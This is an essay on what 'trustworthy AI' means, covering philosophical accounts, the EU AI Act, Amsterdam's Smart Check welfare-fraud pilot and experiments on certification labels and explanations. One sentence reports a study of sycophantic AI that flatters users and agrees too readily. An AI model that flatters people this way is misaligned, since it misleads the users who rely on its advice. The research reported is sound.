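Zanotti and colleagues defend the idea of trust in AI by distinguishing it from trust between people. Both kinds require reliability and something more, which gives some assurance to people who are vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. In their example, a person climbs a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. The climber's assurance comes partly from Jessie's moral obligation not to let go on purpose. With AI, it comes from features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. On this view, Ryan is right that trust between people involves motives or obligations, but wrong to require them of machines.

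Zanotti and colleagues argue that recognising a distinct kind of trust for AI does not mean lifts and thermostats will need their own kinds too. They say AI is different because people use it for decisions that seriously affect human lives, and because it often works with little guidance and in ways nobody can follow.

Their proposal describes the European guidelines well, but it is a less convincing reason to call the attitude trust. Jessie has an obligation to the climber and can answer for letting go. A good result on a fairness test is evidence about the software, but the software has no obligation to the applicants. Zanotti and colleagues also argue against stretching "reliable" to include ethics, because companies might then treat ethics as a design problem and people might escape responsibility. The term "trustworthy AI" carries a similar risk, since a fair, transparent system still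 sounds like something engineers can finish and ship.

### When reliability is enough

Other philosophers accept a simpler standard. In *Grounds for Trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) asked when people are justified in believing the result of a computation too complex for anyone to follow. Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that people are justified if the result comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of this can come from checking the program against its specification and the world, testing whether small changes upset its results, its past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

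An assessor could gather all four kinds of evidence about a CV screener without understanding the model. They could compare the extracted text with the original CVs, change the CVs' layouts, ask earlier customers how well the screener worked, and get experienced recruiters to review a sample. As Zanotti and colleagues point out, this approach applies the word "trustworthy" to a system's outputs rather than to the whole system. That is useful here because the screener's score might deserve belief for an ordinary CV but not for a two-column one.

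Confidence should also change as evidence comes in. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* develops a reliability-based account of credences, which are beliefs held with a degree of confidence. An employer might be 95% confident in version 4.3 of the screener and much less confident in version 4.4 on the day it is released.

Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) applied computational reliabilism to medicine and argued that a doctor may be justified in believing a reliable system's diagnosis but still has to decide what to do for the patient. Similarly, a score of 41 might be an accurate prediction but not a good enough reason to reject someone without reading their application.

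Reliability-based accounts also raise a problem about supervision. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues (2021) define trust in medical AI as a doctor's willingness to rely on it without seeking further information about its abilities, for example by monitoring it. This definition has some appeal, since a person who asks someone to drive straight home and then secretly follows the car the whole way (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) hardly seems to trust the driver. But human oversight is one of the seven European requirements. If trust means that people stop checking, a recruiter who supervises a trustworthy system properly should not trust it. The title of Zanotti's later paper, *AI Systems Should Be Trustworthy, Not Trusted* (2025), seems the right policy for hiring software.

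### Trusting the people behind the system

When people call a technology trustworthy, they may be talking about its makers. Someone who crosses a bridge, for example, trusts the people who built and maintain it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of public views on a decision-support tool for use during childbirth, holds that only moral agents can be trustworthy, but that everyday talk of trustworthy technology can refer indirectly to the people and processes behind it.

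Companies may not be better candidates for trust than software. Baier later acknowledged that her account, which emphasises goodwill, does not easily cover organisations. Hawley went further and argued that people would lose little if they stopped distinguishing trust from reliance when dealing with groups. If Hawley is right, telling an applicant to trust the provider instead of its product means little more than telling them to check that the provider is reliable.

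In *Trusting groups*, Bennett (2023) replies that an account based on commitments can make sense of trust in groups. This seems right for the hiring case. A provider, unlike its software, can sign a contract, break it and have to answer in court. But the provider's contract is with the employer, and applicants are usually not party to it, so their claims against the provider depend mostly on the law.

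The philosopher Fei Song suggests trusting the whole network of people and machines, provided the people are trustworthy and the machines reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every part works well. Suppose a well-meaning provider accurately trains its model on an employer's honest records of who performed well, and a conscientious recruiter uses the model's ranking of applicants as instructed. If the employer used to give women few chances to do the work that earned high ratings, the shortlist may still contain few women. An assessor who approved each part separately would miss the problem.

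### Where corporate power disappears from view

In *The Legal Life of Trust* (2026), the legal scholar María Angel argues that the choice of what to call trustworthy has political effects. She traces how the object of trust has changed in digital regulation. Privacy scholars wanted companies that hold personal data to owe their users legal duties of loyalty, and online platforms had "Trust & Safety" teams to deal with harmful content. In both cases, the trust was in organisations that regulators could identify and place under obligations. In AI policy, "trustworthy" came to describe the system itself, and audits, benchmarks and safety tests reinforced this change by measuring the system's performance.

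The change made trustworthiness easier to standardise and audit, but in Angel's view it also played down unequal power and vulnerability, two defining features of trust relationships. If only the system is considered, vulnerability means the risk of a technical error, whereas considering the company too adds the risk that one firm will dominate a market, manipulate citizens or weaken democracy. For a job applicant, a wrong score from one employer's software is a setback, but if most employers in the industry buy the same software, the same error could shut the applicant out of a career. Testing the software's accuracy on a single vacancy would not show this.

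AI governance pays more attention to organisations than this argument might suggest. The AI Act's quality management standard and ISO/IEC 42001 both concern the organisation, and METR looked inside the company when it assessed Anthropic. But these mostly deal with how a company manages its products and risks. An auditor could follow either standard fully without asking how much of the market the company controls or whether applicants have any real alternative, so Angel's main point still holds.

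She wants regulators to use trust to examine incentives and power across the whole system that produces AI. She also acknowledges a danger that critics saw in the earlier privacy proposals, which is that asking powerful companies to be trustworthy can make their power look legitimate. For example, a company that runs a dominant hiring platform could treat applicants kindly and still keep its dominance.

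### A word that is here to stay

Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, takes a position between the critics and the defenders. He shares the critics' worry that people who trust software may hold the wrong party responsible. But he thinks trying to correct everyone's vocabulary would waste effort, because "trustworthy AI" was already too common among policymakers and companies to dislodge. The AI Act has since written the phrase into law, which supports his view.

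Freiman suggests that philosophers should focus on how the public can take part in decisions about AI, and on what distrust reveals. Distrust can be useful evidence. If older applicants avoid an employer because of its software, someone should find out what happened to them before trying to reassure them. The advice is sensible, but assessors must still work out for themselves what "trustworthy" means in each document.

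Karoline Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI Ethics*, reviewed how ethics guidelines use the two terms and argued that AI ethics overloads the idea of trustworthiness. When the word covers safety, fairness, privacy, the environment and every other worthy aim, it risks becoming a buzzword that researchers can't put into practice. It can also hide conflicts between aims, such as keeping detailed logs and protecting applicants' privacy, and it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

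The philosopher Onora O'Neill offers a better way to judge the word's usefulness. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), which Ryan quotes, she observed that misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust are both common. More trust is therefore not good in itself. People need help to trust those who deserve it and to withhold trust from those who don't.

Imagine ten CV screeners, six good and four bad. Employers trust five of the good ones and one of the bad ones, so they judge eight of the ten correctly. An advertising campaign then persuades them to trust all ten. A survey would show trust rising from six screeners to ten, but employers would be right about only six and would be relying on three more bad screeners than before.

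### What changes for an assessor

Suppose that an assessor has to report on the CV screener. The main views would lead to different investigations:

| View | What the assessor examines | Who answers for problems | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan | The software's reliability and, separately, the organisations' conduct | The people and organisations that develop and use it | The software performs badly, or an organisation betrays those who depend on it |
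| Kelp and Simion | Whether the software does what software of its kind is for | Not settled by the account, since the obligations belong to the software | The software does not fulfil its function, even if it works as designed |
| Zanotti and colleagues | Accuracy, fairness, transparency and human oversight | The people who design and use it | The software is inaccurate, or is accurate but unfair or needlessly obscure |
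| Durán and co-authors | The evidence that its outputs are usually correct | Whoever acts on an output | An output comes from a process that is not reliable for that kind of case |
| Angel | The provider's incentives and power, and how dependent others are on it | The companies, and the wider system that gives them power | A company can harm people who have no way to avoid it, even if the software works |

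Every assessor in the table except perhaps Angel's would want to know about the two-column CVs. The assessors would disagree once the provider had repaired the fault. Suppose the provider knew about the missing text for three months, told nobody, and then quietly released a corrected version. Tests of the new version would find nothing wrong, so an assessor who looked only at the software would pass it. An assessor who followed Ryan or Angel would also have to investigate the three months of silence.

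Now suppose that another provider finds the same fault, immediately warns its customers to read two-column CVs by hand, and admits that a repair will take until spring. Its software is less reliable than its rival's, but the company has behaved much better. An employer choosing between the two needs to know both facts, and a single grade for trustworthiness would not show them both. Whether or not an assessor thinks software itself can be trustworthy, the assessor's report should give separate findings on the software and the organisation, and name the person at each company who has to answer for them.

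## What do relational accounts say a list leaves out?

An organisation can meet every requirement on an official list and still give people good reason not to trust it. Relational accounts explain this by treating trust as a relationship that depends on the parties' history, power and obligations. Even if assessors stopped testing software and examined only the companies and public bodies behind it, critics would still want to know how the organisation had treated people before, whether people could refuse to deal with it, who chose the standard it met, and whether that standard meant the same thing to everyone. Critics often present these concerns as one argument, but some are much better supported than others.

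### Approval before the relationship begins

Under the AI Act, a provider must show that a high-risk system complies before selling it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that nobody can establish trustworthiness at that point. They call it "a longitudinal concept", meaning that an organisation earns and keeps it through repeated checks, communication and accountability.

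Their argument starts from the wording of the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which sought to ensure that high-risk systems were trustworthy by requiring a conformity assessment. To comply, a system had to have "acceptable" remaining risks, and in most cases the provider would decide whether it did. In effect, a system would count as trustworthy when its own maker considered its risks acceptable. The final Act kept the word "acceptable", and providers of hiring software still assess their own systems.

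Laux and colleagues object that using "trustworthy" to mean only "approved" takes away the idea's main use, which is to let people ask whether their trust is well placed. People could then no longer use the word to question the approval.

A comparison supports their point about time. Suppose two employers use the same version of the same CV screener. When applicants complained last year, the first employer reopened their files and the second sent them a form letter. An applicant has good reason to trust the first employer more, even though every test of the software would give the same result for both.

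However, an assessor can examine history too, for example by looking up how an employer handled last year's complaints. The Act also requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and monitor it after sale. And history can mislead people. The Nimrod aircraft had flown for decades before the fire that killed its crew, while a new company with no record may be honest. Laux and colleagues write of the "conceptual futility" of labelling a complex system trustworthy before it reaches the market. That goes too far if the label reports a good test, but they are right that a label can't replace a record of how the organisation behaves.

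### People who cannot refuse

A person who needs welfare can't apply to a different government. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, point out that many AI systems affect people who have little choice, voice or recourse. Asking those people to trust a system, they argue, places moral demands on the vulnerable instead of requiring commitments from the powerful. Laux and colleagues similarly note that citizens often have to use and pay for public services whether or not they want AI involved. María Angel's concern about dominant companies extends the point to hiring, because an applicant can't avoid a screening tool that most employers in the industry have bought.

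Someone can be trustworthy even when the people they deal with can't refuse. An unconscious patient has no say in who operates, yet the surgeon may deserve complete trust. But being able to leave gives a customer some protection against bad treatment, and people without that option need another kind, such as an appeal to somebody who can change the decision. Applicants under New York's hiring law have very little of either, because the employer need not offer them another selection process.

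An assessor who tested only the software would not learn whether people can refuse it. The same error rate does more harm when they have no alternative, so their ability to refuse should affect how many errors are acceptable.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Laux and colleagues contrast paternalistic risk regulation, in which experts decide which risks people should run, with participatory regulation, in which those people take part in the decision. Laux and colleagues consider the AI Act largely paternalistic because it leaves most of these judgements to developers. The Commission's proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and public authorities, but none for the people a system makes decisions about. The final Act lets people complain to an authority and gives some of them a right to an explanation, but only after the system is in use.

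Laux and colleagues searched two databases in April 2022 for work on trust and AI in the public sector. They found 541 different papers and kept 71, of which 38 mainly discussed what ought to happen and 33 mainly reported or modelled what does happen. The first group tended to favour participation, stressing public accountability, informed consent and openness about failures. This preference among scholars isn't evidence that participation produces better systems. None of the 33 empirical papers had studied EU citizens.

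The same concern applies to the people who wrote the lists. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the 2019 guidelines, complained that industry was heavily represented in it. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes those guidelines as the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness. *From Shortcut to Sleight of Hand*, a critique by a multidisciplinary group, says in its subtitle that the guidelines' checklist approach "does not work". It considers the guidelines important partly because European rules can affect people far beyond Europe, as the EU's data protection law has. Those people had no vote on the list, and even inside the EU, the European Ombudsman has asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more open.

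A requirement can be right even if the wrong people wrote it. Accurate logs, for example, help Applicant 212 no matter who first thought of them. Who writes a standard matters most when expertise can't settle what it should require, as in the choice between measures of fairness. Whoever makes that choice must be able to decide legitimately on behalf of the people affected.

### The same word in different places

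Amugongo and colleagues also argue that the usual tools for trustworthy AI rest on Western assumptions, particularly an emphasis on individual rights and autonomy. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy which holds that a person becomes a person through relationships with others, and that moral value lies in mutual care and the good of the community.

The difference might matter in medicine. A hospital that wants to respect patients' autonomy might explain an AI system's result to the patient alone. Where families usually make serious medical decisions together, that could exclude people the patient wants to involve. Amugongo and colleagues cite the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso, who found that opaque medical AI leaves gaps in the exchange of information, in responsibility and in informed decision-making. Ewuoso thinks that a better explanation of the model is necessary but not sufficient,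 and that patients' communities should also take part in the process.

One reply is that the main principles already have worldwide support, since 193 states adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. But governments can agree that AI should be transparent and still disagree about who should receive an explanation. A good list could allow for such differences by requiring a provider to find out what the people affected want to know.

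Contrasts between Western and African ethics also have limits. People in any community disagree, and some patients would hate their relatives to hear the diagnosis. Amugongo and colleagues try to allow for this with a principle of "respect for persons", which recognises both individual choice and communal ties.

They are less convincing when they write that trustworthiness "is a relation that people do or experience". People experience trust, but they sometimes trust a swindler who doesn't deserve it. Local values can help determine what an organisation must do to deserve trust, but people's feeling of trust can't be the test of whether the organisation has done it.

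### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair algorithm

Amsterdam is the best case for testing these objections because the city followed nearly all the standard advice. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the city's welfare AI system, Smart Check. The Pulitzer Center carries their joint story, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

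When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may send it to investigators. They can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

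The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow fairly easily. The model used fifteen facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. Developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The city consulted academics, its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the city also carried out data protection and human rights impact assessments, trained staff not to trust the model too much, and had an employee check every application the model flagged.

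The city also consulted the Participation Council, a fifteen-member advisory body of welfare recipients and their representatives. City employees presented the plan in autumn 2021. The council's comments led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop age, but the council's members still opposed the project. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They argued that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

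Two months later, the first test results came in. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that, among competing measures of fairness, officials chose the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. A different measure would have reversed the result, because among the applicants it flagged, the model was wrong about 39.6% of those with Dutch nationality and 33.3% of those without it.

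The model had been trained on about 3,400 past investigations. To correct it, the city gave less weight in training to cases in which an applicant with a non-Western nationality had deserved investigation, and more weight to cases in which such an applicant had not. It did the opposite for applicants with Western nationalities. This almost removed the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups, but it widened the gap on the measure the city had not chosen and made the model less fair to parents.

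The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the middle of 2023, and the bias changed direction:

| Stage | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex | By parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women | No comparison |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; non-Western applicants, almost twice as likely as Western ones | Men, by 14% | Parents |
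| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men, as before | Parents, by a wider margin |
| Pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% | Parents |

The model also flagged more people than the city intended, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold for flagging too low. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city could have fixed the excess flagging by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

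Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose that half the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. Even if it treated both sexes alike in the long run, a gap of 22% or more in either direction would appear about one time in thirteen. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said officials could not "definitely" say that the system wasn't discriminating. He wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

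Journalists could not produce these figures themselves, because privacy law prevented the city from giving them the applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports instead wrote tests that officials ran on the real data. The city could not exactly reproduce all its earlier results. But the figures made the city's own project look bad, so officials are unlikely to have invented them.

### Did the safeguards work?

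Smart Check's defenders can fairly point out that the city decided beforehand what would count as failure, measured it, published the plan and stopped when the results were bad. It did this within months, while the Dutch student finance agency used its discriminatory rule for eleven years. The tests also revealed a bias among caseworkers that nobody had measured before.

The timing of the discovery also supports Laux and colleagues. An assessor who certified the model in spring 2023 would have had genuine test evidence that it treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost equally. The unfairness appeared only when the city used the model on new people, so the certificate would have been out of date by the end of the summer.

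Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, told the reporters that Amsterdam had used every tool in "the responsible-AI tool kit" but still pursued a fundamentally bad idea. The Participation Council raised the same kind of objection in its letter. If scoring every applicant is disproportionate when 3% commit fraud, removing bias from the scores doesn't make it proportionate.

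The city assessed the effect on human rights, but the recipients' representatives had reached the opposite conclusion about their rights, and they could only advise. Members of the elected city council learned of the pilot in the month officials had planned to start it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said that questions such as what kind of profiling is justified belong to politics or ethics, "and that's something you cannot put into a checkbox".

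De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. It could use similar data and methods, but recipients might well have welcomed it, because its errors would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigator at the door. The suggestion shows how much a system's purpose matters, and the city had fixed the purpose of its own system before most of the testing began.

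Stopping the project also had a drawback, because Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, thought the city had avoided this uncomfortable fact. Anyone who argues that a system should not exist needs to compare it with whatever would replace it. The Participation Council could at least claim to be consistent, since Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said it had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

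The tests deserve credit for stopping a bad system, but they came too late to settle whether the city should have been building it. By then the project had cost half a million euros, and no elected official had voted on that question. If the council had voted in 2021, it might have approved the project, but it would have known that the recipients' representatives opposed it.

### When distrust is reasonable

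De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have accepted Smart Check. He thought its members were too emotional and feared another scandal. They had reason to fear one. According to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful on human rights grounds. The government had resigned over false accusations in the childcare benefits system. Amsterdam had once used a fraud scorecard that counted applicants' gender, neighbourhood and education as risk factors.

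People whom institutions have treated badly may have good reason to doubt credentials that satisfy everyone else. The philosopher Naomi Scheman, whom Laux and colleagues cite, calls this "rational distrust of the apparently trustworthy". Amugongo and colleagues likewise describe mistrust as a legitimate response to structural injustice rather than a failure to correct.

A calculation with invented figures shows when this is right. Suppose that a welfare recipient believes, from experience, that one in five fraud-detection systems treats people fairly. The city announces that a new one has passed its assessment. If assessors pass 90% of fair systems but also 60% of unfair ones, the recipient's confidence should rise from 20% to only 27%:

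(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

Further assessments of the same kind would add little, because an unfair system that passed one would probably pass the next. But if assessors passed only 5% of unfair systems, a pass should raise the recipient's confidence to about 82%. The claim that more compliance shouldn't be expected to remove distrust is therefore true when the assessments are weak. It is too strong as a general rule, because reasonable distrust should fall when a system passes a test that unfair systems usually fail.

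People can also have good reasons to distrust a good system. For example, they may distrust an honest new official because of what predecessors did. Their suspicion is mistaken but reasonable given the evidence they have, and the official can only supply better evidence and wait.

Some opposition does not depend on evidence about performance. When the UK began requiring annual reports to Parliament on experiments with animals, public mistrust of scientists and drug companies apparently rose, according to work by Onora O'Neill that Laux and colleagues cite. If people thought the experiments were wrong, accurate reports would reasonably have made them more worried. Similarly, no accuracy figure ought to change the mind of a person who thinks the state shouldn't score welfare applicants.

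Amsterdam's published record since the pilot gives recipients mixed evidence. The city immediately gave journalists its code and helped them find its mistakes, which few governments would do. Yet in its register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process does on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry lists the system as out of use but omits the pilot's results. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, the city credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on the algorithm but doesn't mention that the council wanted it stopped. This may be simple neglect, but anyone relying on those two pages would think the city had built a fairer system with the help of the people it affected.

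### Thresholds, capture and the climate of trust

Regulators still have good reasons to want a list. An authority that fines one employer and not another has to show that it held both to the same rule. This is much easier with a duty to keep logs for six months than with a duty to maintain a respectful relationship with applicants. A relationship duty might also favour a large company that could afford to sponsor community events. Laux and colleagues, who criticise the Act, also warn against "framework shopping", in which developers without binding rules pick whichever ethical framework suits their commercial interests. A purely voluntary relational framework would give them another option.

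Participation can also come under the control of the institution it is meant to influence. In January 2024, the municipality of Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council, saying an evaluation had found that it was not functioning properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check, and nothing shows that the two were connected. A year later, the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) created a successor with six to twelve members. The city's executive recruits the first members, appoints all of them, and chooses a non-voting chair. City staff may help write the advice, following the members' wishes. Members of the old council can't join, which the city says gives other people a turn.

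Each of these rules has a reasonable purpose. Unpaid volunteers on welfare need practical support, and the executive must expressly consider any advice that arrives on time. After the first appointments, the advisory council also fills half the seats on the committee that nominates new members. But a city that wanted a friendlier council could use the same rules to get one, then report that it had consulted the people affected. An assessor who ticked a box for participation would have no way to tell whether the city had done this.

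In *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, Ho and Caals (2024) defend the Act while taking its relational critics seriously. They reject the charge that it confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. In their reading, the Act sets up an environment in which people can reasonably decide what to trust, and the risk rules are one part of it. They write mainly about healthcare, where patients can't check every doctor, nurse and machine themselves. Patients depend on others to do the checking and on signs that it has been done, such as the CE mark. The mark is backed by the providers' duties, national authorities that can investigate providers, and advisory bodies that include civil society.

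This is a better account of what regulation can do than the idea that it can produce trust directly. People who have never met a provider may still have reason to use its system if they know somebody will catch and punish a provider that cheats. This account also fits the relational view that trust depends on institutions and how they act over time.

The defence works only if the institutions do their job. Ho and Caals themselves borrow an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes environments that exploit the mental shortcuts people need to get by. A CE mark could exploit such a shortcut if job applicants took it for an outside inspector's approval when the provider had awarded it to itself and no authority ever checked. The agency enforcing New York's hiring law missed most of the potential problems that the state's auditors later found. The EU's rules for hiring and welfare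 systems don't apply until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how often European authorities will check whether a mark is deserved.

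## Do people trust AI more when requirements are met?

Governments expected people to trust AI systems more, and use them more, once the systems met the requirements. Researchers have mostly tested this by showing people a sign of quality, such as a certification label or an explanation of an output, and asking how much they trust the system. People often report somewhat more trust. There is weaker evidence that they act differently, and very little that they get better at telling good systems from bad ones.

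### Trust, reliance and calibration

Studies of trust in AI measure at least three things. Stated trust is what people report, usually in a questionnaire. Reliance is what they do, such as following the software's advice. Calibration is how closely their reliance tracks the software's performance. For example, a well-calibrated recruiter accepts the software's correct recommendations and overrules the wrong ones.

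People's stated trust in AI often doesn't match how much they rely on it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of people who say they trust an AI system but don't use it, and also describes the reverse. In one study across several cultures, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

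An example with invented figures shows why the difference matters. Suppose hiring software labels each of 100 CVs "suitable" or "unsuitable" and is right about 80 of them. The recruiter can accept or overrule each verdict. The table compares the recruiter's decisions under three arrangements: the software alone, the software with a certification label, and the software with warnings on the CVs it may have misread.

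| Measure | Software alone | With a certification label | With warnings on doubtful CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter's stated trust, out of 100 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Correct verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 78 | 76 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| All verdicts accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 96 | 80 |
| Right decisions by the recruiter, out of 100 | 84 | 80 | 92 |

With the software alone, the recruiter accepts 72 correct verdicts and overrules 12 wrong ones, making 84 right decisions. After seeing the label, the recruiter trusts the software more and almost stops overruling it, so right decisions fall to 80. With the warnings, the recruiter reports the same trust and accepts the same number of verdicts as at the start, but makes 92 right decisions. A researcher who measured only stated trust would recommend the label, even though it leads to the fewest right decisions.

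### Certification labels

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as hiring, then rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. Participants then learned about a real Swiss label for digital services and rated the same two systems again, imagining that both had earned it.

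With a label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use them rose by about 8 and 5 points, respectively. These are small to medium effects, and people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

The study had no control group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Between the two ratings, the researchers asked participants whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Participants could easily have guessed what the study was about and adjusted their answers.

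The team also interviewed twelve people, who liked the label's criteria on security and data protection. Some pointed out that the label did not cover how often the AI was right, and worried that it could lead to "blind trust". Only two said the "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected.

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Beyond Black Boxes* because they randomly assigned people to see a label or not. They ran three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 participants, using fictional systems such as MyJob, which decides whether to invite job applicants to an interview. The largest experiment used a British sample chosen to resemble the population by age, gender and ethnicity. On a seven-point scale, people who saw a label rated the system's competence and reliability at 5.06 on average, compared with 4.27 for those who did not. Their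 intention to use it averaged 4.04, compared with 3.40. The label had about the same effect for high-stakes and low-stakes systems.

Part of that difference may arise because the researchers told the comparison group that the system had not received a label, which could have made them suspicious. Most companies don't mention the certificates their products lack.

The experiment with 232 people also compared a plain label with one listing the seven European requirements. The longer label raised ratings of competence and reliability by about half a point more than the plain one. Supporters of the European list can take this as evidence that its contents matter to people. But MyJob did not exist, so nobody could have audited it, and participants would presumably have responded the same way to a dishonest label. The experiments therefore show that a label can increase trust, but not whether a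 given system deserves that trust, which depends on the quality of the audit behind the label.

People who had rated a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less than people who had seen no label did (3.92 against 4.21 on the same scale). This would improve calibration if the unlabelled systems on the market were worse, but would harm it if the unlabelled product came from a careful small firm that could not afford an audit.

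Two other experiments found little or no general effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group got investment software with no information about its quality. A second group learned that TÜV, a German inspection body known for checking cars, had certified the software. A third learned that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the software worked correctly, and a fourth got a human adviser.

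A proof of this kind should be the best evidence of the three, because it covers every possible input instead of a sample of test cases. Yet average trust in the software was 3.16 out of 5 with no information, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. Average investments were about €51,700, €54,500 and €56,000, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. People who heard about the proof felt they understood the software better than those who got no information, although few of them could have followed such a proof.

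The wording may explain why this result differs from the one for MyJob. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the certificate did not ensure that the software functioned correctly, and that the proof did not ensure that the software met appropriate standards in how it worked. De Almeida and colleagues told theirs that a panel of experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, and gave no such warning. If stating a certificate's limits removes its effect, then labels raise trust partly because people read too much into them. The experiments also differed in other ways, so testing this would require showing people the same label with and without the warning.

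Participants in the investment study paid more attention to results. Trust differed substantially between those told that the adviser had gained 10% a year and those told that it had lost 3% a year. An investment firm's customers eventually learn what returns it earned, but Applicant 212 never finds out how well the hiring software judged everyone else, and so has little besides labels and hearsay to judge it by.

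Labels can also change how much trust people report without having much effect on what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people on AI that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. Warnings about the flattery lowered people's trust in the AI's morality by up to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, and their trust in its performance by 0.11. But the warnings had only a limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. Recruiters whose employer warned them about its software's faults might likewise report less trust but keep accepting the ranking.

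### Does the word "trustworthy" matter?

The philosopher Mark Ryan wanted people to say "reliable AI" rather than "trustworthy AI", partly because "trustworthy" suggests that software has motives. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judge three situations involving AI in cars. The wording made no significant difference to those judgements, but people who had read about "trustworthy" AI attributed more benevolence to the technology.

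The label experiments suggest the same thing. De Almeida and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being". The label increased agreement with such statements in all three experiments, although no certificate attests that hiring software cares about anyone. Ryan was therefore right to expect the word to encourage a mistaken idea of what software is like. The experiments did not test his further worry, that people will then blame the software instead of the company.

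### Explanations

Official lists recommend explanations partly so that people can understand and challenge a decision, but many researchers have studied whether explanations increase trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20² = 0.04). Results varied considerably between studies, most of which measured trust with questionnaires.

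Some researchers have also measured behaviour. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of this research, lists several such studies with mixed results. In a 2018 experiment by Yu and colleagues, reported trust rose but behaviour did not change. Both increased in experiments by researchers of the same name in 2017 and 2019.

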